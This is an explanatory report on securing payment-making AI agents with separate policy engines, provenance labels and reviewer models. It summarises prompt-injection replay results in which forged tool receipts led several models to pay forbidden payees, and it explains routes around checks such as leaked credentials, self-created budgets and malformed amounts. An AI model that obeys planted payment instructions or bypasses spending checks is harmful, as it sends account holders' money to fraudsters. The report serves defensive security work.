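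Hardware with its own allowlist would also refuse to pay the fraudster, but it needs a reliable record of past payments. Many devices store this record on the host. After the agent pays the rent, the attacker could restore an older copy in which the monthly total is still $300 and have the device approve another $1,200 to the landlord. A counter inside the device that can only increase lets the device detect the old copy.

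A check further from the agent is harder to attack but usually has less information about the task. The bank can see the account number and the amount, but not that the tenant asked for only one rent payment. A developer may therefore want more than one check, such as a detailed policy in a separate service and a simple monthly limit at the bank.

### Ways around the policy engine

Let *E* be the set of transfers that the policy engine would allow and *D* the set of transfers that the agent can cause without it. The agent's payment authority includes

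*E* ∪ *D*,

which means everything in either set. Stricter rules make *E* smaller but have no effect on *D*. If the agent holds the bank password, *D* contains every transfer that the password permits, however carefully the tenant wrote the policy.

Credentials can reach an agent by accident. During setup of the agents-pay package, a file named `.env.local` holds the wallet provider's secrets in plain text until the developer deploys the system. AWS warns that the agent must never read this file. An agent helping a developer debug a failed installation might open it, which would put the secrets in the model's input and perhaps in the harness's logs.

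The ability to edit the policy is just as dangerous, because an attacker can add a payee and then make a request that looks legitimate. Editing supplier records has the same effect if the policy allows payments to any supplier on file.

An agent may also be able to pay without going through the policy engine, for example with a card saved in its browser or through accounting software that pays approved invoices overnight. AWS notes that some agent frameworks have their own payment integrations, which bypass the agents-pay policy check. To find these routes, the developer can switch off the policy engine and try to pay through every tool the agent has. Any payment that succeeds has bypassed the engine. This test can miss a credential that no tool currently uses but that an attacker could find, so the developer should also search the agent's files, memory and permissions.

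### What happens when the check fails

A policy engine should fail closed and deny the payment when it cannot complete its checks. For example, the database that holds the monthly total may be offline, or the amount may be in a currency that the rules do not cover. Denying the payment in these cases applies fail-safe defaults, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarises as basing access on permission rather than exclusion.

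In the rent example, if the policy engine treated a missing monthly total as zero, anyone who could crash the database could give the agent another $2,000 to spend. Letting the agent send payments directly to the bank during an outage would be worse, because an attacker could then remove all the limits by causing an outage.

The agents-pay script denies every payment until someone has written a policy file. To be valid, the file must either list the approved recipients or explicitly allow any recipient, but not both. The script also gives similar reasons for all refusals. If it named the exact field that failed, a dishonest website could work out the policy by changing its payment request until the message changed.

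Failing closed could leave the tenant with a late fee if an outage falls on the day the rent is due, so the tenant needs a way to pay by hand that the agent cannot use. Retries also need care because a payment may have gone through even if no reply arrives. The agents-pay script handles one such case by resending the same authorisation, so that a repeated request cannot charge the user twice. It makes up to five attempts by default.

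### Shared hosts, administrators and software

A single failure could compromise both the agent and the policy engine, even if a diagram shows them in separate boxes. Designers should therefore minimise what the two share, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism.

Containers are a common way to keep programs apart, but containers on one machine usually share an operating system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker move between them. The code that Salt Labs got Manus to run could have reached a policy engine in the same environment more easily than one on another machine.

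A shared administrator login can undo the separation without any software flaw. If a developer uses one login to maintain the agent and edit the policy, an attacker who steals it from the agent's machine can do both. Coding assistants make this problem more likely. AWS's *Create a payment session* recommends a tool that lets an AI coding agent set up the payment system, including its spending sessions. A coding agent with these permissions could read a malicious web page, follow its instructions, and create a session for the attacker.

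The agents-pay package separates session creation from the agent that spends the money. A person must type "approve" in an interactive terminal, and there is no option to skip this step. AWS warns that an agent running under the person's account could still operate the terminal, so it recommends keeping the administration tool on a separate machine and denying the agent permission to create sessions.

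A shared software supply chain is harder to notice. If the harness and the policy engine both install a library from the same publisher, a malicious update can compromise both, even when they run on different machines. The agents-pay script contains a fixed list of genuine USDC contract addresses, which prevents an administrator from pasting in a lookalike, but anyone who could publish a malicious version of the script could also change the list. Using few libraries, fixing their exact versions and reviewing updates before installation reduce this risk.

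### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. Its payment service became generally available on 18 August 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Agents use it mainly for small purchases from websites and online services, often for less than a dollar and often over x402. The service combines a separate policy engine with a wallet held elsewhere, showing how several of the placements can work together.

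The user puts money into a wallet at Coinbase or at Privy, which is owned by the payments company Stripe. The user then separately gives the agent permission to spend from the wallet and can revoke that permission later. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that both steps take place on the wallet provider's own pages, which the agent cannot access. The agent therefore never receives the user's card details.

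#### The session budget

Every payment belongs to a payment session, which has an expiry time and can have a maximum total. An example in AWS's documentation sets a limit of $100 over 60 minutes. When a server asks for an x402 payment, the session limits apply before the wallet signs:

1. A plugin in the agent's software calls the payment service and identifies the session and wallet to use.
2. The service checks whether the session is still open and whether the payment fits within the remaining budget.
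3. If the payment passes both checks, the service gets a short-lived token, which it uses to instruct the wallet provider to sign the payment.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* states that the budget check is deterministic and runs in AWS's infrastructure. A manipulated model cannot raise the limit by producing different text.

The service can deduct a payment from the budget before the wallet signs it. If the signing then fails, the service reverses the deduction, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. Suppose an agent has spent $98 of a $100 budget and makes two requests for $1.50 at the same time. If the service deducted money only after signing, both requests could pass the check and the total would reach $101. If it instead checks the budget and deducts the payment in one indivisible step before signing, only one request can go through.

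Reversing a deduction is safe only if no usable signature exists. If the wallet signed the payment but its reply got lost, restoring the $1.50 would let the agent spend it again. The service needs to check whether the wallet signed, or retry with the same identifier, before it restores the money.

AWS describes the session as a time-limited context that "optionally enforces a spending budget". Without a budget, a compromised agent can keep spending until the session expires, the wallet is empty or the agent reaches a limit set by the wallet provider.

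#### Who can create a budget

A budget limits an agent only if the agent cannot create another budget. AWS therefore divides the work among four roles, which are sets of permissions that people and programs can use. The ManagementRole can create payment sessions, but an explicit rule prevents it from making payments. The ProcessPaymentRole can make payments but cannot create sessions. A third role is for administrators, and the payment service uses a fourth to retrieve credentials.

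AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* warns developers not to let one role both create payment sessions and spend from them, because its holder could "bypass payment limits by creating new sessions with elevated budgets". For example, an attacker who had used up a $100 budget could create a new session with a $1,000 budget.

In May 2026, during the service's preview, *feat(payments): add AgentCore Payments as first-class CLI resource* (aidandaly24, 2026) proposed adding payments to AgentCore's command-line tool. The proposed template gave the running agent permission both to create sessions and to make payments. Testing had shown that the payment plugin failed without some of the extra permissions, and an automatic session feature needed permission to create sessions. A comment in the code acknowledged that the template departed from AWS's four-role design and suggested tightening it later.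 The example shows how pressure to make a payment tool work can weaken the separation that protects it, though it does not show that deployed agents have this flaw.

#### Cedar rules on tool calls

AgentCore can also check tool calls against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. The tool calls must go through the AgentCore Gateway, a service between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* specifies that the check happens outside the agent's code.

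A Cedar rule specifies who it applies to, which action it covers and under which conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that permits refunds only if the user is named John and the amount is less than $500. Cedar denies a request if no rule permits it. According to AWS, Cedar also denies a request if one rule permits it and another forbids it.

The tenant's payee check could be written as a Cedar rule that permits a transfer tool to send money only to the landlord's and utility companies' account numbers. Without such a rule, a session with a $2,000 maximum would allow the $1,200 payment to the fraudster.

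Checking the payee is harder for an x402 purchase because the recipient's address arrives in the server's reply, after the Gateway has evaluated the agent's request. A rule based only on the request therefore cannot check that address. An agent that can also browse the web directly may reach a paid site without using the Gateway.

Developers can fill this gap with another check. The agents-pay script compares the recipient in the server's reply with its allowlist, but because it runs on the agent's side, it offers less protection against a compromised harness. *Pay with confidence* (Duffy and Shadab, 2026) describes a system that adds a policy engine called ORACLE, which enforces its own rules before each AgentCore transaction. Such an engine can stop an attacker who controls the harness only if the engine, rather than the agent, holds the permission to make payments. Otherwise, the attacker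 could bypass the engine and call AWS's service directly.

AWS has since extended the service to shopping agents on merchants' own websites. The buyer approves the exact items and total for every charge, and AgentCore keeps a signed record that the agent cannot change, according to The Paypers' *AWS adds agent checkout via AgentCore payments*.

### Does isolation only move the trust elsewhere?

A sceptic could object that the tenant used to trust a model and now has to trust a policy engine, a cloud company and a wallet provider instead. Much of this is true. If the tenant uses a separate service, the rent is safe only if

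- the service's code is correct and its machine is secure;
- nobody untrustworthy can edit the policy;
- the landlord's account number was correct when the tenant added it; and
- the bank rejects payments that the service has not approved.

AgentCore users must place much of their trust in AWS. According to Privy, the service stores the wallet provider's credentials, enforces session limits, signs payments and records transactions. An attacker who took over the service itself could therefore bypass the session limits and use the credentials. Any limits in the user's agreement with the wallet provider would then be very important.

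Separating the policy engine from the model lets people check it far more thoroughly than they can check a model. The tenant's policy has three conditions that a payment either meets or does not, so there are eight combinations, only one of which should result in a payment. A tester can try all eight and then add difficult cases, such as a payment one cent over the limit, a negative amount or the NaN value that once defeated ScopeGate. When Mellafe Zuvic corrected ScopeGate's rule, the correction worked for every later NaN. Training a model to ignore one malicious email does not guarantee that it will ignore the next one.

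The choice of policy language can make rules even easier to check. Cedar rules contain no loops, and their evaluation order does not affect the result. They also cannot open files or use the network, as AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. A reviewer can therefore work out what a rule does from the rule and the request alone.

The systems around the rules are much larger. The operating system, AWS's permission system and the wallet provider's software are too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, and most customers cannot inspect them, so customers have to rely on audits, contracts and the providers' security records. But many of these systems already protected bank accounts and company data before agents came into use, and a planted email cannot make them ignore their instructions. An attacker would have to find a software flaw, steal a login or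 corrupt an update, which is usually harder than sending the tenant an email.

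## What a separate check changed in a replay of 4,371 attacks

If a separate policy engine works as intended, it blocks a forbidden payment even when an attacker has persuaded the model to request it. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested this by sending the same attacks to the same models, both with a check on every payment and with no check.

### The competition and the replay

The attacks came from a public competition that opened in March 2026 with $6,500 in prizes. Players chatted with an AI agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it transfer money. Uchibeke discarded empty messages and a few that contained personal information, which left 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions.

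Uchibeke replayed the 4,371 attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each attack ran in a short version, with only the player's last message, and in a full version, with all the player's messages in order. Of 244,776 planned evaluations, each a single run of one attack on one model, 225,964 finished.

Without the check, the bank carried out any valid transfer the model requested. With the check, ordinary code compared each transfer call with a policy and blocked any call that broke a rule. The model, prompt, settings and tools were the same either way.

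Uchibeke counted forbidden payments from the record of executed transfers. Two language models also judged the transcripts, and one missed 35.6% of those payments.

### How the check decides

The check follows the Open Agent Passport, a specification that Uchibeke published in March 2026. *Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0.0* (2026) has three parts: a passport that identifies an agent and lists what it may do, a decision on each request, and a proof that records the decision. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, gives the steps that run before each tool call:

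1. Deny the call if the passport is not active.
2. Deny it if the passport does not grant this kind of action, or if no policy covers the action.
3. Deny it if the agent's identity has not passed a strict enough verification for the action.
4. Compare the values in the call with each rule, such as a maximum amount or an allowlist, and deny the call if it breaks any of them.
5. Refer the call to a person if the passport requires approval. Otherwise, allow it.

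The software signs and logs every decision. No step uses a language model or reads the conversation. When the paper appeared, the software could not yet refer calls to a person. The design assumes the harness runs the check before every call, so it offers no protection once an attacker controls the harness.

### Five policy levels

The competition had five levels, each with its own policy.

| Level | Payments the policy allows | Attacks |
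|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | 709 |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to any of three listed payees | 938 |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one listed payee, with a daily cap | 578 |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one listed payee, with caps and a required audit code | 1,293 |
| 5 | None | 853 |

Only Levels 2 to 4 give a useful comparison, because their policies allow some payees and forbid others. Level 1 forbids no payees, so the check has no payee rule to enforce.

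At Level 5 the policy forbids every payment, so a working check is certain to block them all. The prompt at that level also told the model to call the transfer tool and promised that a guard would intercept the call. Without the check, payments went through in 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations, largely because the models followed this instruction. With the check on, it blocked all 9,385 transfer calls. This confirms that the code works but is little evidence of how well models resist attacks. Uchibeke therefore left Level 5 out of the main result, although including it would have made the check look far more valuable.

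Each attack ran only at the level where its author had used it, so differences between levels reflect the attacks and prompts as well as the policies.

### Forbidden payments with and without the check

The table shows the results for Levels 2 to 4.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Evaluations in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
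| Evaluations in which a payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Evaluations in which a forbidden payee received money | 140 | 0 |

Without the check, a forbidden payee received money in about 0.18% of evaluations. The check reduced this to zero while still allowing 25,453 of 25,640 transfer calls. It denied the other 187: 148 for a forbidden payee, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for breaching a limit and 9 for a missing audit code.

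However, the payments the check let through were mostly of one routine kind. Of the 25,370 evaluations with a successful payment, 24,814 were at Level 4 and 556 were at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 4, the prompt told the agent to process documented transfers to a single approved address, the account history showed earlier payments to that address, and a verification tool confirmed it.

The two columns also cover slightly different sets of runs. With the check in place, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have no results for the full version of the attacks, and Qwen3.8 Max has only some. Uchibeke therefore also compared only the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and version that finished both with and without the check. A forbidden payee received money in 105 of them without the check and in none with it.

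In the matched comparison, the models requested payments in 25,362 triples without the check and 25,420 with it, a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. The check therefore did not work by making the models more cautious.

### What zero failures in 790 sessions can show

A run of successes does not prove that failure is impossible, so Uchibeke estimated how high the true failure rate could be. The estimate used the session as its unit because the 69,297 evaluations behind the check came from only 790 sessions, and attacks from the same session tend to resemble each other.

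Let *p* be the share of sessions that would get at least one forbidden payment past the check. If the sessions are independent, the probability that all 790 fail is (1 − *p*)⁷⁹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁷⁹⁰ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

790 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

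*p* ≈ 3/790 ≈ 0.38%.

Without the check, 24 of the 790 sessions (3.0%) produced a forbidden payment. Treating every evaluation as independent would have given a bound of 0.0043%, greatly overstating the strength of the evidence.

Even 0.38% may be too low, because the same person could play several sessions. Uchibeke's company blog post about the original event, *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, reports 1,151 sessions but only 459 internet addresses. The bound also applies only to attackers like these players, most of whom tried to talk the agent into paying. It would not cover someone who searched the check's code for a flaw like the NaN error in ScopeGate.

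### Forged verification receipts

Most of the forbidden payments came from faked payee checks. The bank's agent had a tool for verifying a payee before a transfer. In 103 attacks at Level 2, players typed a fake result from this tool showing that the payee had passed, although the tool had never run.

Without the check, forged-receipt attacks sent money to a forbidden payee in 111 of 1,441 evaluations when the replay included the full conversation. They worked on seven models: both DeepSeek models, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max. When the replay included only the player's last message, they worked in one of 532 evaluations. In total, forged receipts account for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments.

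A model that would refuse to pay an unverified stranger may still pay one if it wrongly treats the verification as complete. In the rent example, the fraudster's email could include a fake bank confirmation that the new account belongs to the landlord.

The forged receipts did not affect the check, which let no forbidden payment through in 1,766 evaluations of these attacks. It compared the payee in the transfer call with the allowlist, and the receipts changed neither. A check that asked the model whether the payee had passed verification would have been vulnerable to the same forgery.

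### How few sessions produced the failures

One session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, and ten sessions produced 90% of them. The successful attacks also transferred poorly between models. Of 2,809 attacks at Levels 2 to 4, 73 caused a forbidden payment on at least one model when replayed in full, and none did so on more than five models.

The 0.18% failure rate is therefore a poor forecast of the rate a bank would face. It depends heavily on how many players happened to use a trick that worked, whereas a thief who found one would use it repeatedly.

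The competition's rules probably also lowered the rate. A player won whenever a payment succeeded, and the check was already running during the live event. At Levels 2 to 4, players could win only by finding an approved payee, so they had little reason to keep asking for payments to anyone else. In the replay, 99.4% of the payment requests at these levels named an approved payee. Players facing an unprotected agent would probably have tried harder to pay themselves.

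### The earlier live test

In the original event, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) at Level 1, which had a permissive policy. At Level 5, which had a restrictive policy, they failed in all 879 attempts, and the $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

These figures are weaker evidence for the check because the check ran at both levels. Uchibeke records that it made 586 decisions at Level 1 and denied only five calls, since the policy allowed payments to anyone. The figures therefore compare a policy that allowed almost everything with one that allowed nothing. The company's blog post describes the 74.6% as a result with no enforcement by the Open Agent Passport, but this contradicts the record of those 586 decisions. Players also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence.

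The post calls Level 5 "unwinnable by design". Players had worked this out during the event, and one complained on the competition's page at CTFtime (2026) that people were attacking a locked system for free. Another wrote that, days after the start, the organisers had added a transaction history that revealed the approved payees and made earlier levels solvable. Uchibeke replied that the organisers had added only hints and that nothing important had changed. If the second player was right, the live success rates at those levels combine results from two different tests.

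Unlike in a replay, players in the live event could see each response and change tactics. Uchibeke reports in *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* that they won 87.2% of attempts at Level 4. They won by finding the approved payee, coaxing the agent into revealing the format of the audit code, and submitting a transfer that met every rule. The company reports that every win, at every level, was a payment the policy allowed. No player found a way around the rules themselves, but a payment can meet every rule and still be one the account holder did not want.

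The check added little delay. Its median time over 1,000 requests was 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. A version running on the user's own machine took 174 milliseconds, mainly because it had to start a Python program each time. By comparison, median times for a complete evaluation in the replay ranged from 8.2 to 66.8 seconds.

### Would a better model have been enough?

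Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments at Levels 2 to 4 even without the check, so a bank might choose one of them instead of adding the check. Uchibeke's reply that all 14 models often requested payments is unconvincing, because nearly all those requests named an approved payee.

Players wrote the attacks against agents that ran on Claude, and nobody designed them to beat these five models. The replay sent the same words to every model, whereas Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences they attacked by adapting their attacks.

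Rewording a message cannot change how the check treats a given transfer call. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports some supporting evidence from tests on protecting secrets. With a filter in ordinary code and several model-based defences, none of 5,000 adaptive attacks extracted anything. When the researchers removed only the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the confidential instructions.

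### Legitimate payments and other tools

Every message in the replay came from an attack, so the results do not show how often the check would block a payment that a customer wanted. The tenant might find the check intolerable if it blocked every payment to a new plumber.

A separate check may also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On ordinary banking tasks with no attack, an agent completed 70.8% with the check and 79.2% without it. The test had only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. In two runs, the check refused a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill the agent had read. Other policies would block different payments, so these figures don't apply directly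 to the Open Agent Passport.

The replay used one simulated bank and one transfer tool, and every call to that tool named a payee and an amount. Many real agents have several ways to move money, some of them indirect. At Level 4, the replay software was slightly stricter than the published policy because it required an audit code in the transfer's memo line.

### The author's interest in the result

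Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the study alone. To compensate, Uchibeke registered the plan in advance and released the evaluations and analysis code, so anyone can verify the counts of 140 and zero forbidden payments. The public data omit the reasons for the 187 denials. Uchibeke also withheld the competition software, so an outside team would have to rebuild the bank to repeat the experiment.

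The result of zero forbidden payments with the check is the easiest to believe, because code that correctly compares a payee with a list will reject any payee not on it. The number of forbidden payments without the check depends much more on Uchibeke's choices, such as the prompts and the competition's rules, so an independent test of that number would be most useful.

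## What the policy engine reads

The forged receipts in Uchibeke's replay fooled seven models but did not affect the check, which never read them. Limiting what a policy engine reads can therefore stop some attacks outright, but an engine that ignores emails also misses any true information in them.

The input surface is everything the policy engine reads when it decides on a payment, grouped by who can write each input, which matters more than the input's length. A ten-word memo may be unsafe to read even when a year of transactions from the bank is safe, because a stranger's email can influence what the model writes in the memo.

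### Who can write each input

The table covers an attacker who controls only the model's output.

| Input | Who can write it | What a false value achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | The tenant and anyone with an administrator's login | Adds a payee or raises a limit for every later payment |
| Fields of the proposed payment | The model, and so anyone whose text influences it | Sends the wrong amount or pays the wrong payee, if the rules allow it |
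| Trusted account state | The bank and the policy engine | Makes spent money look unspent |
| Free text, such as memos, explanations and conversation history | The model, the tenant and strangers | Nothing if the engine ignores it, but it may persuade an engine that uses a model |

The stored policy needs the most protection because a single change affects every later payment. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, allows an action if any one of the agent's policies permits it. Adding one permissive policy would override all the strict ones, so the protocol requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

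*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, treats human approvals as part of the system's state, alongside spending totals. Anyone who can write "approved" into that state can authorise a payment, so the policy engine should receive each approval directly from the person who gives it.

Conversation history is the hardest input to classify because it mixes text from many authors. When a session grows too long for the model, the harness replaces earlier messages with a model-written summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as a user message. A policy engine that trusts the latest user message could therefore be trusting text that the summary quotes from the fraudster's email.

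### Malformed requests, persuasion and false facts

Some attacks exploit the code that reads a request. The NaN amount that passed ScopeGate's original ceiling is one example. Another is a request that lists the amount twice, first as $1,200 and then as $12,000. If the policy engine uses the first value and the bank uses the second, the bank pays $12,000 when the engine approved only $1,200.

Persuasion works only on a checker that contains a language model. The model might treat a memo that reads "the tenant has already confirmed this account" as true, but the memo cannot affect code that compares two numbers.

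False facts in the correct format are harder to stop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. An attacker adds a "Correction" entry with a different total, and the agent sends half of the false total. The payment has the right payee and a valid but incorrect amount.

*FORK* (2026), a paper on attackers who learn from refusals, describes a similar case involving rent. A tenant asks an agent to read the landlord's notices and adjust a scheduled payment. A genuine notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. The attacker adds a second notice with a new account number and a rent of 1,450. If the amount is in dollars, it would be within the tenant's $1,500 limit.

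Removing free text from the engine's input eliminates persuasion attacks, provided that the engine contains no model. Using fewer fields with simpler types leaves an attacker less parsing code to exploit, although the remaining code may still have bugs. Limiting the input only partly protects against false facts. The engine can ignore the landlord's notices, but every payment needs a payee and an amount, and the source of those values could be wrong.

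### A minimal request for the rent

The rent needs only five fields:

1. **Payee.** The model sends a short identifier, such as 3, instead of an account number. The engine looks up payee 3 in a directory that only the tenant can edit and finds the landlord's account number there.
2. **Amount.** The model sends a whole number of cents, 120000. An integer field cannot hold NaN or a fraction of a cent.
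3. **Currency.** The model picks a code from a fixed list, here USD, so that nobody can mistake 120000 cents for 120,000 yen.
4. **Obligation number.** This identifies a debt in the engine's own records. Obligation 41 might be January's rent of $1,200, owed to payee 3.
5. **Nonce.** As in a signed order, this prevents a repeated request from being paid twice.

Let *a* be the amount in cents, *d* the sum still due on the obligation and *s* the total paid this month. The engine allows the payment only if

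- the payee is in the directory and on the allowlist;
- the obligation is owed to that payee in that currency;
- 1 ≤ *a* ≤ 150000 and *a* ≤ *d*;
- *s* + *a* ≤ 200000; and
- the nonce is new.

The engine then subtracts *a* from *d*. The false notice of a $1,450 rent no longer works because only $1,200 is due. The obligation number also stops a compromised model from overpaying the landlord, which the original policy allowed. The nonce alone could not prevent overpayment because the model can choose a new one for each request.

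This works only if the obligations are genuine. The tenant can enter the lease once and have the engine create an obligation each month. If the agent could create obligations from emails, it could create one for the false rent.

The directory needs the same protection. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language in which a rule can name one directory lookup as the only valid source of a recipient's address. Its example is an agent that emails a report, but the method also suits payments. The software stores the address from that lookup and compares it with the recipient in each later call. If another lookup returns a different or malformed address, the software cancels the stored one. An attacker who controls the directory can still supply a false address, which the software will accept.

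### What the request leaves out

The request omits the account number because the directory has it, and the running total because the engine keeps its own. It omits the model's explanation, the landlord's email and the conversation because none of the rules uses them. It has no "approved by the tenant" field because a manipulated model would fill it in itself. The engine should also reject any field it does not recognise, as Santos-Grueiro recommends in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026).

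The landlord may need a memo to match the payment to the right tenant. The engine can write "January rent" itself from the obligation's record. A memo written by the model could carry planted text to the next reader, as the description of the €0.02 transfer did at Bunq. If a system must copy outside text, Santos-Grueiro would keep it in a field that has no authority over the action, and treat it as untrusted again when another program reads it.

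Existing payment formats are less strict. x402 payments carry three text fields whose contents the protocol does not restrict: the address of the purchased resource, a description and a reason (Stantchev, 2026, *Hardening x402*). Both the seller and the facilitator receive these fields. Stantchev built a filter to remove personal information from them and tested it on 2,000 synthetic records. The reported scores imply that the recommended version missed about one in six personal details, so leaving a field empty is more reliable.

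Uchibeke's published refund policy comes closer to the minimal request. It requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. The software checks the reason code against a list of permitted codes, so the reason cannot contain an argument. However, the sample format accepts any number as the amount, and the sample rule denies only amounts above the limit. A negative refund would pass both unless another check caught it.

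### Provenance for payees outside the directory

The five fields are enough for regular bills, but the tenant may also want to pay a new plumber. The agent should be able to use the plumber's account number if the tenant types it, but not if it appears only in an email. To tell these cases apart, the engine needs the number's provenance, or where it came from. Surapani and colleagues recommend examining provenance together with delegated authority at every tool call, because an agent may have the authority to pay even when the text that prompted a particular payment carries no authority.

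One label for a whole tool call is too crude. In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. With a single label, the system must either block this legitimate email or let the page choose the recipient too.

Their system, PACT, labels each value separately. Each label contains a set of sources *O* and a trust level *τ*. When software combines two values, the result has the label

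(*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂)).

When two pieces of data are combined, the result keeps the sources of both and the lower of their trust levels. Copying a fraudster's account number into a summary therefore doesn't make the number trustworthy. In a controlled test, turning off source tracking between steps reduced the share of attacks blocked from 100% to 80%.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines provenance checks with short-lived permissions. The policy writer marks the user's instruction and selected application data as trusted, and free-form retrieved text as untrusted. The policy also lists the protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap rejects a protected argument if only untrusted text supports it. An account number that the tenant typed is acceptable even if an email repeats it.

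A payment goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes a transfer and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill. AgentCap does not trust this declaration, but checks that the policy permits it for transfers.
2. The policy engine checks the recipient's provenance and the session's history. The sample banking policy requires the agent to have obtained permission to read the balance first.
3. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token. In the sample policy it lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
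4. A separate gateway checks the signature, expiry, remaining uses, agent, action and resource, then forwards the call.

The token identifies the type of action and the resource, but its listed contents include neither the payee nor the amount. The design therefore depends on trusted software to submit the same call the engine checked. An attacker who controlled that software could change the payee after approval.

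Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks of planted attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office settings, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The researchers wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks and finalized them before the test. They ran each model on the same tasks with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap | Loss on tasks with no attack |
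|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

AgentCap also did better than Progent, where a model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed only 59.64% of user tasks under attack, because its policies often failed to cover legitimate values and blocked them.

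The zeros for GPT-5.4 are partly due to the model, since the same policies let some attacks through with GPT-4o. Some of those attacks were meant only to produce a misleading reply, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled. The sample banking policy protects the recipient but not the amount, so it would not catch the false "Correction" to the dinner bill.

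Each result comes from a single run against a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knew which fields lacked labels could probably do better. A company would also have to write policies for tasks it had not yet seen, whereas the researchers had descriptions of the test tasks.

Labelling is the main difficulty for any such system. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that tracking individual fields adds nothing if every field inherits the trust level of the document it came from. Automatic labelling is possible but unreliable. On 20 real tools, Fan and colleagues correctly identified the purpose of arguments 87.1% of the time and their provenance 77.4%.

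Even correct labels can block a payment the user wants. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill in it. The account number appears only in the file, so AgentCap would reject it unless the policy trusted that field. *Agent-Sentry*'s sample answer allows the payment because the user asked for it and the file contains a plain bill with no instructions to the agent. A forged bill could look just as plain, and Fei and colleagues prove that no check on text alone can tell apart two records that look the same.

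### Model-based reviewers with restricted inputs

Fixed rules work for a payment with five fields, but an agent in a web browser may pay by clicking buttons on sites its developer has never seen. Several companies therefore use a second model to review proposed actions, and some limit what that model reads.

Google's Chrome browser has a reviewer called the User Alignment Critic. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that one model reads web pages and plans each action, and the Critic then checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The Critic sees only metadata about the action, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context, but its job is also simpler because it only approves or rejects actions. The agent is also designed to pause and involve the user before completing a purchase,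 so payments don't depend on the Critic alone. Berschadski (2026) describes the same arrangement eight months later in *Future Mode Part 2*. Neither account gives an error rate for the Critic.

Brave's browser also keeps raw web content away from the reviewer, but lets the reviewer read the agent model's response. The company expects this to reduce the risk of manipulation but not eliminate it. An attacker who steers the agent can still influence the response that the reviewer judges.

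Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides more evidence, although it concerns coding rather than payments. It describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions, and the agent's own messages because they may contain persuasive excuses. Adding both back made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

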